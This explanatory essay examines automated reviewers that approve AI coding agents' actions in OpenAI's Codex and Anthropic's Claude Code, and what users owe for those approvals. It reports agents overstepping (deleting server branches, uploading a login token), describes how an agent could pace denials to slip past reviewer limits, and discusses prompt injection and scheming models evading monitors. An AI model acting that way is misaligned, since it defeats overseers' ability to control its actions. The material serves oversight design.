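# Human oversight of agent actions approved by an automated reviewer, and whether users should treat those approvals as their own

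## Approval prompts, automated reviewers and the two questions they raise

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so companies that build agents have usually made them stop and ask the user for permission before a risky step. Since the spring of 2026, the main coding agents have offered the option of sending the request to a second AI model, an automated reviewer, which approves or blocks the action while the user does something else. OpenAI's version, in its coding agent Codex, is called Auto-review. Anthropic's version is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, Anthropic says, "reviews actions instead of you". Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

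Having a model review an agent's actions raises two questions. The first is whether a human is still "in the loop". The second is what users take on if they treat the model's approvals as their own.

### One command, from request to execution

A software team keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. Developers work in branches, which are parallel versions of the code. After a few years, a repository may hold dozens of branches that nobody seems to use. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the old ones.

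The agent cannot delete anything by itself, because a model produces text and a surrounding program, the host software, turns some of that text into action. The agent has the host list the branches with the date of each one's last change, then picks six that have not changed for half a year. It proposes a command, `git push origin --delete` followed by the six names, which would remove those branches from the team's shared server.

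Each of these proposals is a tool call, a single action that an agent asks its host software to carry out. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies a tool call as a short structured message containing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a weather tool with "New York" as the location. The branch deletion has the same format, and no branches have been deleted at this point.

What happens next depends partly on the sandbox, a technical boundary on the files and networks an agent can reach without asking. If the sandbox allows no network access, the command fails, even if the developer would have approved it. If the sandbox does let the agent reach the team's server, it cannot distinguish an abandoned branch from one that a customer's release depends on. Whoever answers the permission prompt has to make that distinction. The prompt is a request that pauses the agent until someone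 approves or refuses one action. The host shows the command, the developer approves it, and the host runs it and returns the result to the agent.

An automated reviewer changes one step in this sequence. The host sends the tool call and part of the conversation to the second model, whose verdict replaces the developer's answer. In code, a person and a model are nearly interchangeable as approvers. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* documents this for Inspect, the software the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models. The approver in Inspect can be a person, a fixed rule or a model, and there are five possible decisions: approve the call, modify it, reject it, escalate it to the next approver, or terminate the run. A person has fewer options than a program, because someone at the terminal cannot enter a modified tool call.

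### What an approval does

When a person approves the branch deletion, the approval may serve several purposes at once. It is a chance to stop a harmful act, it can bring in knowledge the agent lacks, it records that somebody consented, and it settles who is responsible for the result. A model's approval serves some of these purposes better than others.

Of the functions of human approval, stopping harmful acts is the one an automated reviewer preserves best. A model can refuse a command, and it can examine the two-hundredth request of the day as closely as the first. People find that hard. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of design guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that sending every agent action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. Whether a model does better depends on its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and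 a test that compared 1,053 people with an automated reviewer bears directly on this. AWS advises against letting a language model classify risk if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent making the request, because an attacker's text could persuade it that the action is harmless. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional addition. A person can be fooled too, but an agent and a model reviewing it may both be fooled by the same sentence if they read the same web page.

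Knowledge is a harder case. The developer may know that one of the six branches looks abandoned only because the customer who depends on it gets one update a year, or that a colleague on leave has unfinished work in another. These facts aren't in the repository, so a reviewing model can use them only if somebody has written them down where it will see them.

A person answering a prompt can draw on their own knowledge only if the prompt shows enough to bring it to mind. AWS lists as a known mistake giving reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning behind it, the data it rests on or its likely consequences. Some prompts show even less. Docker sells a gateway through which companies control what their agents may call, and according to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the gateway's confirmation request names the tool and the reason for asking but omits the raw arguments. A developer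 who got such a request would learn that a branch-deleting tool was about to run but not which branches it would delete, so her approval would add very little that a model's would not.

An automated reviewer changes what the user consents to. If the developer approves the command herself, the record shows that she agreed to delete these six branches, but if the reviewer approves it, she has agreed to let a model decide requests of this kind. AWS describes a similar shift for standing approvals, where a person approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead without asking. The person then exercises judgment when granting the approval instead of before each action. AWS therefore tells builders to tie each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and says that a grant with no such limits effectively removes human oversight from a whole class of operations. Turning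 on an automated reviewer is a very wide grant, but the reviewer still examines each request made under it. A user who has the reviewer on because they never changed a default setting has consented to less than one who read about it and switched it on.

An automated reviewer cannot by itself do the last job of an approval prompt, which is to settle who answers for the result. A model can't compensate anyone for lost work or be fired. A person who clicks yes is the obvious candidate for blame, even if the click was careless, but when a model approves, the candidates include the user, the user's employer and the company that supplies the reviewer. A rule, contract or court then has to decide who is responsible.

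### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when an action does not run until a person has approved it. A human is on the loop when actions run without prior approval while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop when nobody can do either. The tiers in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* illustrate all three, although AWS does not define the terms this way. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval, medium-risk actions run with the operator's knowledge, and low-risk, reversible actions simply run.

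Under these definitions, the answer to the first question is fairly clear. An action that only an automated reviewer approved had no human in the loop. The developer might be on the loop if she reads the commands as they scroll past and can press stop. This gives little protection against a deletion that takes a second, though she might stop the agent before it deletes more branches. If she has gone to lunch, she is out of the loop. She can be in all three positions in one afternoon without changing a setting, because some requests still reach her even with the reviewer on. The term "human in the loop" is therefore better applied to a single action than to a product.

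The loop terms cover only the time around the action, but a person can also exercise judgment earlier, when setting the rules, or afterwards. In the branch case, the developer could decide in advance that the agent may delete branches whose names begin with "tmp" but may never touch those that begin with "release". She is then judging kinds of action without having seen a specific case. When the agent proposes its command, she can see the six names and can still refuse. Afterwards she knows the most, because she can see what was deleted, but she can only repair any damage.

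Reviewing an action afterwards is more useful when the action can be undone. Someone who still has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it in a minute, but nobody can recall a password that has been sent outside the organization. Anthropic recommends another of Claude Code's modes, which accepts file edits without asking, to users who would rather review the changes in their editor afterwards. This seems sensible for edits that are easy to reverse.

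An automated reviewer replaces the user's judgment when an action is proposed, but the user can still exercise judgment when choosing the settings beforehand and reading the log afterwards. A defender of these systems can therefore fairly say that human oversight continues, provided the user does exercise some judgment at those other stages. A user who accepts the default settings and never opens the log has not exercised judgment at any stage.

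### Who else relies on the person

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, also addresses who should answer the prompt. Its development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The tools page in the 28 July 2026 release warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with "the ability to deny tool ...". It also recommends that applications show users confirmation prompts, "to ensure a human is in the loop". That wording is current. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, according to the MCP blog, and the working draft on the official MCP site keeps both sentences.

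In standards documents, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reasons after weighing the consequences, while MUST marks an absolute requirement. According to the same page, the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. A host that lets a model answer the prompts therefore breaks no binding rule of the protocol, but it departs from the recommendation, which refers to a human and to the user. The sentence about confirmation prompts makes it hard to argue that a user keeps "the ability to deny" merely by being free to interrupt the agent.

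The previous release, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), appears stricter because its overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the document gives such words their technical force only when they are in capitals. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce the principle.

Tool authors still have some reason to expect that a person will be asked. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive, and according to a post by its maintainers (2026), the most common use of these labels is to decide when the host should ask for confirmation. In their example, which is close to the branch case, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent tries to use a deletion tool, and a dialog lists what will be deleted before anything happens. Outreach, a sales software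 company, passes this expectation on in its *Tool Annotations* documentation, which marks destructive tools with the instruction "client should prompt".

An author who counts on that dialog may leave out other protections, such as a recycle bin or a limit on how many items one call can delete. If a model now answers the prompt, the author has no way to notice. The fields that MCP requires in a tool call identify the tool, its arguments and the client software, but not who approved the call.

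It is unclear how many tool authors rely on a human to confirm actions, and those who do have had fair warning. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call the labels hints and advise everyone to rely on fixed controls, such as sandboxes and network limits, for real guarantees. They also report that developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction. Tool authors can therefore hardly claim that anyone promised them a human reviewer, though they can point out that the standard recommends one and that nobody announced the switch to an automated reviewer.

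Administrators are in a similar position. A company can set Docker's gateway to require confirmation before certain tool calls, but the request goes to the same client session that made the call, and an autonomous client can answer it programmatically. Docker therefore says the mechanism provides neither administrator approval nor separation of duties (having one person propose an act and a different person authorise it), and tells companies to forbid outright any operation that must never run.

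In Claude Code, a tool author can mark an MCP tool as requiring user interaction. Anthropic says that calls to such a tool prompt the user directly and never reach the classifier. This protection depends on the author knowing about the marking and the host honouring it. The protocol's community has also started to write rules for when the user is absent. Under a draft extension for file transfers, which the Model Context Protocol blog presented in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, but follows "agent policy" when no user is there.

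### The own-approval principle

The own-approval principle is one answer to the question of what users take on. Under this rule, a user answers for an action that an automated reviewer approved as if the user had approved it. The case for it is that the user gave the agent its task and access, stands to gain from the work, and could have kept the approval prompts. The rule also keeps users from using the reviewer's approval as an excuse. But it is ambiguous, because "as if" can mean three different things.

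The most natural reading concerns outcomes. If the customer's branch is gone, the developer has to get it restored, explain herself to the team and bear any losses on her side, however she behaved. This holds even if the supplier's reviewer made the mistake and she had no way to test the reviewer beforehand. These points are important in deciding who should ultimately cover the loss, but she can answer to her colleagues and still have a claim against the supplier.

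On another reading, the user owes the precautions in setup, and the checking, that a careful approver would take. Since she no longer sees each command, she has to put the effort in when she can still judge. She might protect the release branches on the server, give the agent credentials that cannot delete them, write down the exceptions that only she knows, and read the list of deletions the same day. This reading fits Anthropic's advice that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations. Taking such care does not determine the outcome, since a developer may do all of this and still lose the branch, or do none of it and keep the branch.

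On the remaining reading, the user may say that she reviewed the action. That is a claim about a past event, and taking responsibility for the outcome cannot make it true. People can become responsible by agreement or by rule, even for things they never saw. The owner of a haulage firm may have to pay for a crash that one of his drivers caused, but he would be lying if he told the police that he was driving.

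The difference matters because other people act on what they hear. If a colleague asks about the six branches and the developer says "I reviewed the deletions", the colleague probably won't check them. If she says "the automated reviewer approved them, and I'll answer for it", the colleague may check the list while copies still exist. The false statement prevents a check that the colleague might otherwise have made, and taking responsibility for the damage later doesn't replace that check.

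Treating the model's approval as the developer's own gives her, at most, an approval. It does not make the model's review hers too. Even if she had approved the deletions herself, that would not mean she had reviewed them, because people click yes on commands they have not read. To say truthfully that she reviewed the deletions, she has to read the list of them, and if she reads it on Friday for something the agent did on Tuesday, she should say that as well.

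## OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex

Two settings control what Codex may do on a user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the sandbox mode determines which files the agent can read and change, and the approval mode determines when it has to ask the user for permission. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands, all without network access, and it must ask before doing anything else. Until April 2026, a user who wanted to avoid these requests could switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the requests. Auto-review, which OpenAI released late that month, keeps the sandbox and has a second Codex agent answer the requests.

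### A request at the sandbox boundary

Suppose the developer who wants her old branches deleted has Auto-review on. The agent can read her local copy of the repository without asking. Deleting branches from the team's server requires network access, so the agent submits the exact command and asks to run it outside the sandbox. Codex sends this request to the reviewer instead of to her.

OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says the reviewer works from a compact transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the proposed action. The transcript excludes the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the action and gives a rationale.

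A written policy guides the reviewer's decisions. OpenAI publishes the default version, which tells the reviewer to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and taking destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. But the reviewer approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the research post that OpenAI published a week after the launch.

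Deleting the branches is destructive, but the developer did ask for old branches to be removed, so the reviewer has to judge whether her request covers these six. Approval would be reasonable, since none of them has changed for half a year. The transcript doesn't mention the customer who depends on one of them.

OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions instead of having the main agent check its own. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate agent that only reviews actions doesn't have that pressure, and OpenAI can test and improve it independently. The two agents are still similar, since the reviewer is also a Codex agent. The reviewer also reads some of the same untrusted material, because its transcript includes tool outputs, an arrangement AWS advises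 against.

Besides shell commands, the reviewer handles network requests that the sandbox has blocked, file edits outside the permitted folders, the agent's first visit to a new website in its browser, and calls to MCP tools whose labels or settings require approval. The approval dialog that some tool authors count on may therefore never appear.

### Denials, overrides and app prompts

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex passes the rationale back to the main agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only if there is a materially safer way. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. In the branch case, a safer way might be to write the six names into a file for the developer to check. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

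An agent could also respond to a denial by rewording its request until the reviewer approves it. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and Codex ends the agent's turn (its work on one message from the user) after repeated denials. According to OpenAI, the limit is three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit matters because any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that repeatedly got two denials and then an approval would never reach three in a row, but it would reach ten denials on its fourteenth request. An agent denied on every sixth request could continue indefinitely.

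A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and pick the action from a list of up to ten recent denials, and Codex will try it once more. Her approval covers only that exact action in that context. The retry still goes through the reviewer, with her approval noted, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that class of action. This makes sense for a company that doesn't want its staff to waive a ban on sending out customer data, but it also lets a model overrule a person who has examined and approved a specific action.

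Some prompts bypass the reviewer and go straight to the user. With Computer Use, which lets Codex operate desktop apps by clicking and typing, Codex asks the user before it operates a new app. The user's answer covers the app as a whole rather than each click inside it. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that the user can also mark an app "Always allow" and can send Codex a task from her phone while her Mac is locked at home. Because "Always allow" is a standing approval, she may have given it weeks before she sends the task.

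### A reviewer swap, not a permission grant

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate as far as the settings go. Turning it on doesn't add writable folders, open network access or weaken protected paths, and the same commands need approval as before. If the user has told Codex never to ask for approval, the reviewer has nothing to review.

But Trębacz and colleagues also write that Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". This is accurate too, and it matters more to someone who has to answer for the results. Suppose Codex asks to delete six branches while a developer is at lunch. Under manual approval, the branches stay intact until she answers. With Auto-review on, the sandbox is the same, but the branches may be gone when she returns.

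### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. That is a 240-fold difference, in line with OpenAI's claim that Codex stops "roughly 200x" less often. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings, so they may vary a lot. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user reports a dashboard on which the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the team had selected.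 Turns and actions are different units, so this doesn't contradict the 7.2% in the snapshot, but it suggests that some teams use the reviewer much more heavily than OpenAI does. The user also asked what the reviewer does and whether it can be turned off, so they had hardly agreed to adopt its approvals as their own.

In the snapshot, the three requests that reached a person were ones the reviewer had denied and for which the agent found no safer alternative. This supports a narrower claim than the one Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, made when Auto-review launched, that it reduces human approvals "to only when they're really needed". A person's judgment would be most valuable on a dangerous request that the reviewer is about to approve by mistake, but those requests don't reach a person.

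### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI ran several tests before it adopted Auto-review internally. Two of them covered overeager actions, which are meant to help with the user's task but go beyond what the user authorised, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the agent will read.

| Result | Cases tested | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | Real requests to leave the sandbox, from OpenAI's internal traffic | Requests approved |
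| 99.93% | All actions in the internal deployment, including those inside the sandbox | Actions that went ahead |
| 90.3% | Synthetic overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | Cases denied |
| 99.3% | Synthetic prompt injections: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outside servers | Cases denied |
| 96.1% | The hard set of MonitoringBench, made up of whole sequences of actions | Sequences with at least one action the reviewer would reject |

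The first two figures measure convenience. Trębacz and colleagues got the 99.1% by taking requests that users had approved in March 2026 and checking how often Auto-review approved them too. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks what users approve. This is reassuring only to the extent that those users were paying attention, and OpenAI justifies Auto-review partly by arguing that users often don't pay attention.

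The safety tests use synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The 99.3% figure for prompt injection covers three kinds of attack. In a footnote, the team reports that it falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. They add that the missed cases were mostly not serious enough to block, often in the researchers' own judgment as well. That may be right, since a test can label harmless actions as dangerous. But the figures that include deletions are more relevant to a developer worried about her branches, and both are close to 90%.

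The 96.1% is the share of test sequences in which the reviewer rejected at least one action. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports it as the share of malicious behaviour that the reviewer catches, but a sequence counted even if the reviewer rejected only a harmless step, or rejected something only after the damage was done.

### A worked example with an assumed base rate

A miss rate of 9.7% (the other side of the 90.3%) says little by itself about how many mistakes a user will have to answer for. That also depends on how many dangerous requests there are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement. If the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot and the 90.3% both hold, then a million actions give:

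- 1,000,000 × 0.072 = 72,000 reviews
- 72,000 × 0.001 = 72 dangerous requests
- 72 × 0.097 ≈ 7 wrong approvals

Under the own-approval principle, the user is responsible for those seven, even though she never saw the commands. Whether she can recover anything from OpenAI depends on its terms of use.

A developer whose agent takes 10,000 actions would have about a 7% chance of encountering even one wrong approval, and could easily conclude that the reviewer doesn't make mistakes. A company with 100 such developers should expect seven wrong approvals across their million actions. Responsibility for the approvals therefore poses a different problem for an organization than for an individual. The company has to consider how much harm those seven will do.

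The number of wrong approvals is proportional to the assumed share of dangerous requests, so if 1 in 100 requests were dangerous, there would be 70. If all 72 dangerous requests were prompt injections of the kinds in the 99.3% test, the reviewer would miss about 0.5 of them on average. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is too optimistic if an attacker finds a method that works and reuses it.

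Wrong approvals would also be hard to find afterwards. At the snapshot's rates, the reviewer would approve about 71,300 of the 72,000 requests, and roughly one approval in 10,000 would be wrong. Someone who picked 100 approvals at random and read them carefully would have about a 1% chance of finding a wrong one. It would make more sense to search the log for deletions, uploads and changes to security settings, and read those. The denials would also be a poor guide to danger, because only 65 of about 700 would have stopped something dangerous.

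### The case against frequent prompts

OpenAI argues that these mistakes are worth accepting because frequent prompts make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that when Codex asks too often, some users switch to Full Access, after which the sandbox no longer blocks malicious code or data theft, and the only protection left is the model's own training. Others write standing rules that are much too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allow every command that begins with "python", which lets Codex do nearly anything, since it can run any Python program. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Users who keep answering the prompts may approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of being asked.

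Frequent approval requests also reduce productivity, since an agent that must wait for permission to load a web page can't work for long in the background. But the safety argument is more interesting, because it implies that a strict rule can protect people less than a lenient one they will put up with.

The strength of the argument depends on what the user would otherwise do. For someone who would switch to Full Access, Auto-review is clearly better, because it keeps the sandbox and adds a check. For someone who would read every command, it is better only if the reviewer misses fewer dangerous actions than they would, and Trębacz and colleagues give no human miss rate to compare with the reviewer's. Their evidence on broad rules comes from inside OpenAI and includes no figures. Still, if people at an AI company write broad rules, other users probably do too.

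Users can also reduce the number of prompts without handing the rest to a model. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI recommends first fixing the sandbox by adding the specific folders the agent uses and allowing precise commands, such as the one that runs the tests. Turning on Auto-review doesn't fix an existing rule that is too broad. Commands that the "python" rule allows never reach the reviewer, so a user who wrote that rule has to delete it before Auto-review can check those commands.

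### What Auto-review does not protect against

OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human and automated red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are working on fixes but don't expect this kind of system ever to offer the deterministic guarantees of a fixed rule. For example, if the team's server blocks the deletion of release branches, it does so every time, however the request is worded.

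OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or carry out its plan inside the sandbox without making a request. OpenAI recommends other methods, including monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Auto-review can't do this because its transcript leaves out that hidden reasoning.

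The sandbox is a blind spot for the reviewer even if no model is scheming. In the snapshot, the reviewer never saw 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. Most were presumably routine, but an agent with permission to edit the project folder can overwrite work that exists nowhere else without approval. The own-approval principle doesn't apply to these actions, because no reviewer approved them. If the user is responsible for them, it is because she chose the sandbox settings or left them unchanged.

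In a post on persistent agents, OpenAI lists Auto-review as one of several safeguards for its own agents, alongside sandboxing, trusted control services, separate identities for agents, and monitoring.

### Changes since the launch

According to the evaluation post, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. Users can't easily tell whether it still does. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* that OpenAI changed the Codex code on 16 April to request a model called "codex-auto-review" instead of naming GPT-5.4. OpenAI can presumably now change the model behind that label without users having to install anything. OpenAI's release notes (2026) include a 31 July notice that GPT-5.4 will leave Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, but the notice doesn't mention the reviewer. When the user on OpenAI's forum asked which model does the reviewing,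 the answer was "codex-auto-review".

The published figures describe the reviewer as of April 2026, so a user who treats Auto-review's approvals as her own today may be relying on a newer model whose miss rate she has never seen. That model may well be better, since more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests.

The main change around the start of August was in how users turn on Auto-review. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.6* (2026) records a new option, `--approve-for-me`, in a test version of 3 August, and Vaughan dates the stable release, 0.147.0, to 7 August. Users previously had to get three settings right, and if they missed one, Codex went back to asking them for approval. Now they can add this one option when they start Codex. The release also removed `--full-auto`, an older option that set sandbox and approvals together. Vaughan's detailed account of the release mentions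 no new reviewer model or test results.

The option's name comes close to the own-approval principle, since a user who types "approve for me" is asking for approvals on her behalf. Vaughan recommends the option for overnight runs and automated build systems, where nobody is present to approve actions. If a request in one of those runs stops for the user, nobody is there to answer it.

A later version of Codex, 0.167.0 of 5 November, added documentation for command rules that require fresh human approval, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements. A team could use such a rule for deleting branches on the server, and the developer would then see the six branch names before the deletion.

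### Where people remain

People still write the policy, but they often aren't the ones who answer for the results. OpenAI writes the default. A company can replace the part that concerns its own organization, and an individual can set a local policy, but the company's version takes precedence. An employee may therefore have to answer for approvals that a model gave under rules she didn't write and can't change. At OpenAI, administrators also decide which sandbox modes staff can use and which web domains Codex can reach (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI, 2026).

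People also step in when the agent stops. Someone who gets three requests instead of 720 can give each one far more attention, provided she can work out what the agent was doing when it got stuck. The reviewer's rationale should help, because it identifies what looked dangerous.

The remaining job for people is to read the logs, which is also the job they can most easily leave to another model. Codex keeps transcripts of the review sessions on the user's computer by default, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the policy. Companies can collect more, including users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and blocked network requests.

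At OpenAI, the process starts when security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual. An AI triage agent then reviews the Codex logs, including the original request, the approval decisions and what the tools did. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. By that point, one model has proposed the action, another has approved it and a third has interpreted it. OpenAI describes the security team exercising judgment on cases that set off an alert. Deleting six branches with an ordinary command, at the request of a developer who is allowed to delete them, might not set one off.

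## Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, which closely resembles the branch case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote server. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change a production database. Anthropic classes all three as overeager actions.

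Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming a shared branch is its own. The classifier should also stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or one that pursues its own goals, because it blocks dangerous actions whatever their cause.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier runs without review and consists of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any actions the user's own rules allow. The second tier is file edits inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect them through version control. However, version control can only restore work the user has committed. The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes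 to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier reviews these actions.

Auto mode treats the user's rules more strictly than Codex does. It suspends very broad rules, such as the "python" rule that Codex leaves in force, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. It keeps narrow rules in force, such as one that allows `npm test`, the usual command for running a project's tests. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through unseen, and offers a setting that suspends narrow rules too.

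Anthropic has also stopped using the classifier to decide whether to allow commands that delete critical locations, such as the user's whole home directory. The classifier made these decisions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but Claude Code now asks the user, with a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. This keeps a human involved in decisions about some of the most destructive commands without leaving the agent stuck when the user is away. But the check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so it wouldn't apply to deleting branches from a server.

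### Two stages, and a limit on denials

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. The second stage examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Because this is slower and more expensive, it runs only on the few actions that the first stage flags.

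When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

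The limit of 20 counts denials across the whole session, so an agent denied on every sixth request would reach it in Claude Code on its 120th request. The same agent could continue indefinitely in Codex.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to take over at that point. Auto mode originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. Anthropic says that now the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This is more convenient for someone who wants results in the morning, but it gives an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions more chances to get one past the classifier.

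### What counts as the user's permission

The classifier has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. As a basic rule, only what the user said counts as authorisation. If the user asks for a bug fix and the agent decides that the fix requires deleting a database, the request doesn't authorise the deletion. Anthropic also has the classifier treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

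In its current documentation, Anthropic distinguishes hard blocks, which nothing the user says can lift, from soft blocks, which an exception in the settings or the user's explicit intent can lift. By default, the hard blocks cover sending private data outside the organization, and the soft blocks cover most destructive actions. Explicit intent means that the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does.

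Even naming the action may not be enough to authorize it. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" does not lift a block, because it leaves out the branch, which is what makes the action dangerous. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it applies to later ones.

Refusals don't have to be so exact. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and Claude can't lift the ban by deciding that the user's reasons for it no longer apply. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban may be lost when Claude Code compresses older messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

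### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic illustrates what auto mode should stop with an example almost identical to the branch case. A user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches some of them and issues a delete command. The classifier should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on her machine.

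Suppose the developer with the six abandoned-looking branches makes this request. Listing the branches changes nothing, so Claude can do that freely. The command `git push origin --delete`, with the six names, goes to the classifier. The first stage should flag it because it removes branches that are on a shared server and that Claude did not create. The second stage then checks whether the developer gave permission. She asked for old branches to be removed, but she didn't mention the server or name any branches, and Claude decided that "old" meant unchanged for half a year. The classifier should therefore block the command, and Claude can show her the names and ask whether to delete them.

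If she then writes "delete these six from the server" and lists them, she has authorised the deletion in the ordinary sense. She has also had to look at the names, which might remind her of the customer who gets one update a year. The classifier has no information about that customer, so the block helps by returning the decision to someone who might have it.

She can also prepare for this. The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, so she could write there that nobody may delete the customer's branch. Or she could add a rule that makes Claude Code ask her about every command beginning with `git push`, even in auto mode. Anthropic cautions that such a rule matches the command as written, so it would miss a push that begins with `git -C` and a folder name.

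### What the two reviewers read

Auto mode's classifier and Codex's Auto-review both judge an action by what the user wanted, but OpenAI gives Auto-review much more of the conversation.

| Material | Auto mode's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Yes, the relevant ones |
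| Results of tool calls | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Extra checks | Claude Code reports uncommitted work before commands that could discard it | Reviewer can make read-only checks |

Anthropic removes Claude's messages so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because an attacker's text would come in through them. If a web page tells Claude to send the project's passwords to some address and Claude tries to, the classifier sees the attempt, which the user didn't ask for, but not the page. This follows the AWS advice on untrusted content more closely than Codex's design does.

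Claude itself still reads the page, so a separate program scans incoming material and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

The drawback is that auto mode's classifier can't check where the details of an action came from. In the branch case, Codex's reviewer can read the list of dates and see that none of the six branches has changed for half a year, but auto mode's classifier can't tell whether Claude took the six names from a list or made them up. Codex might therefore allow the same deletion that Claude Code blocks, and both decisions could be sensible given what each reviewer had read.

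Anthropic tested other combinations before it settled on this one. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record leaves more room for the agent's own framing. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's messages to recognise a legitimate request, though it can also misread them.

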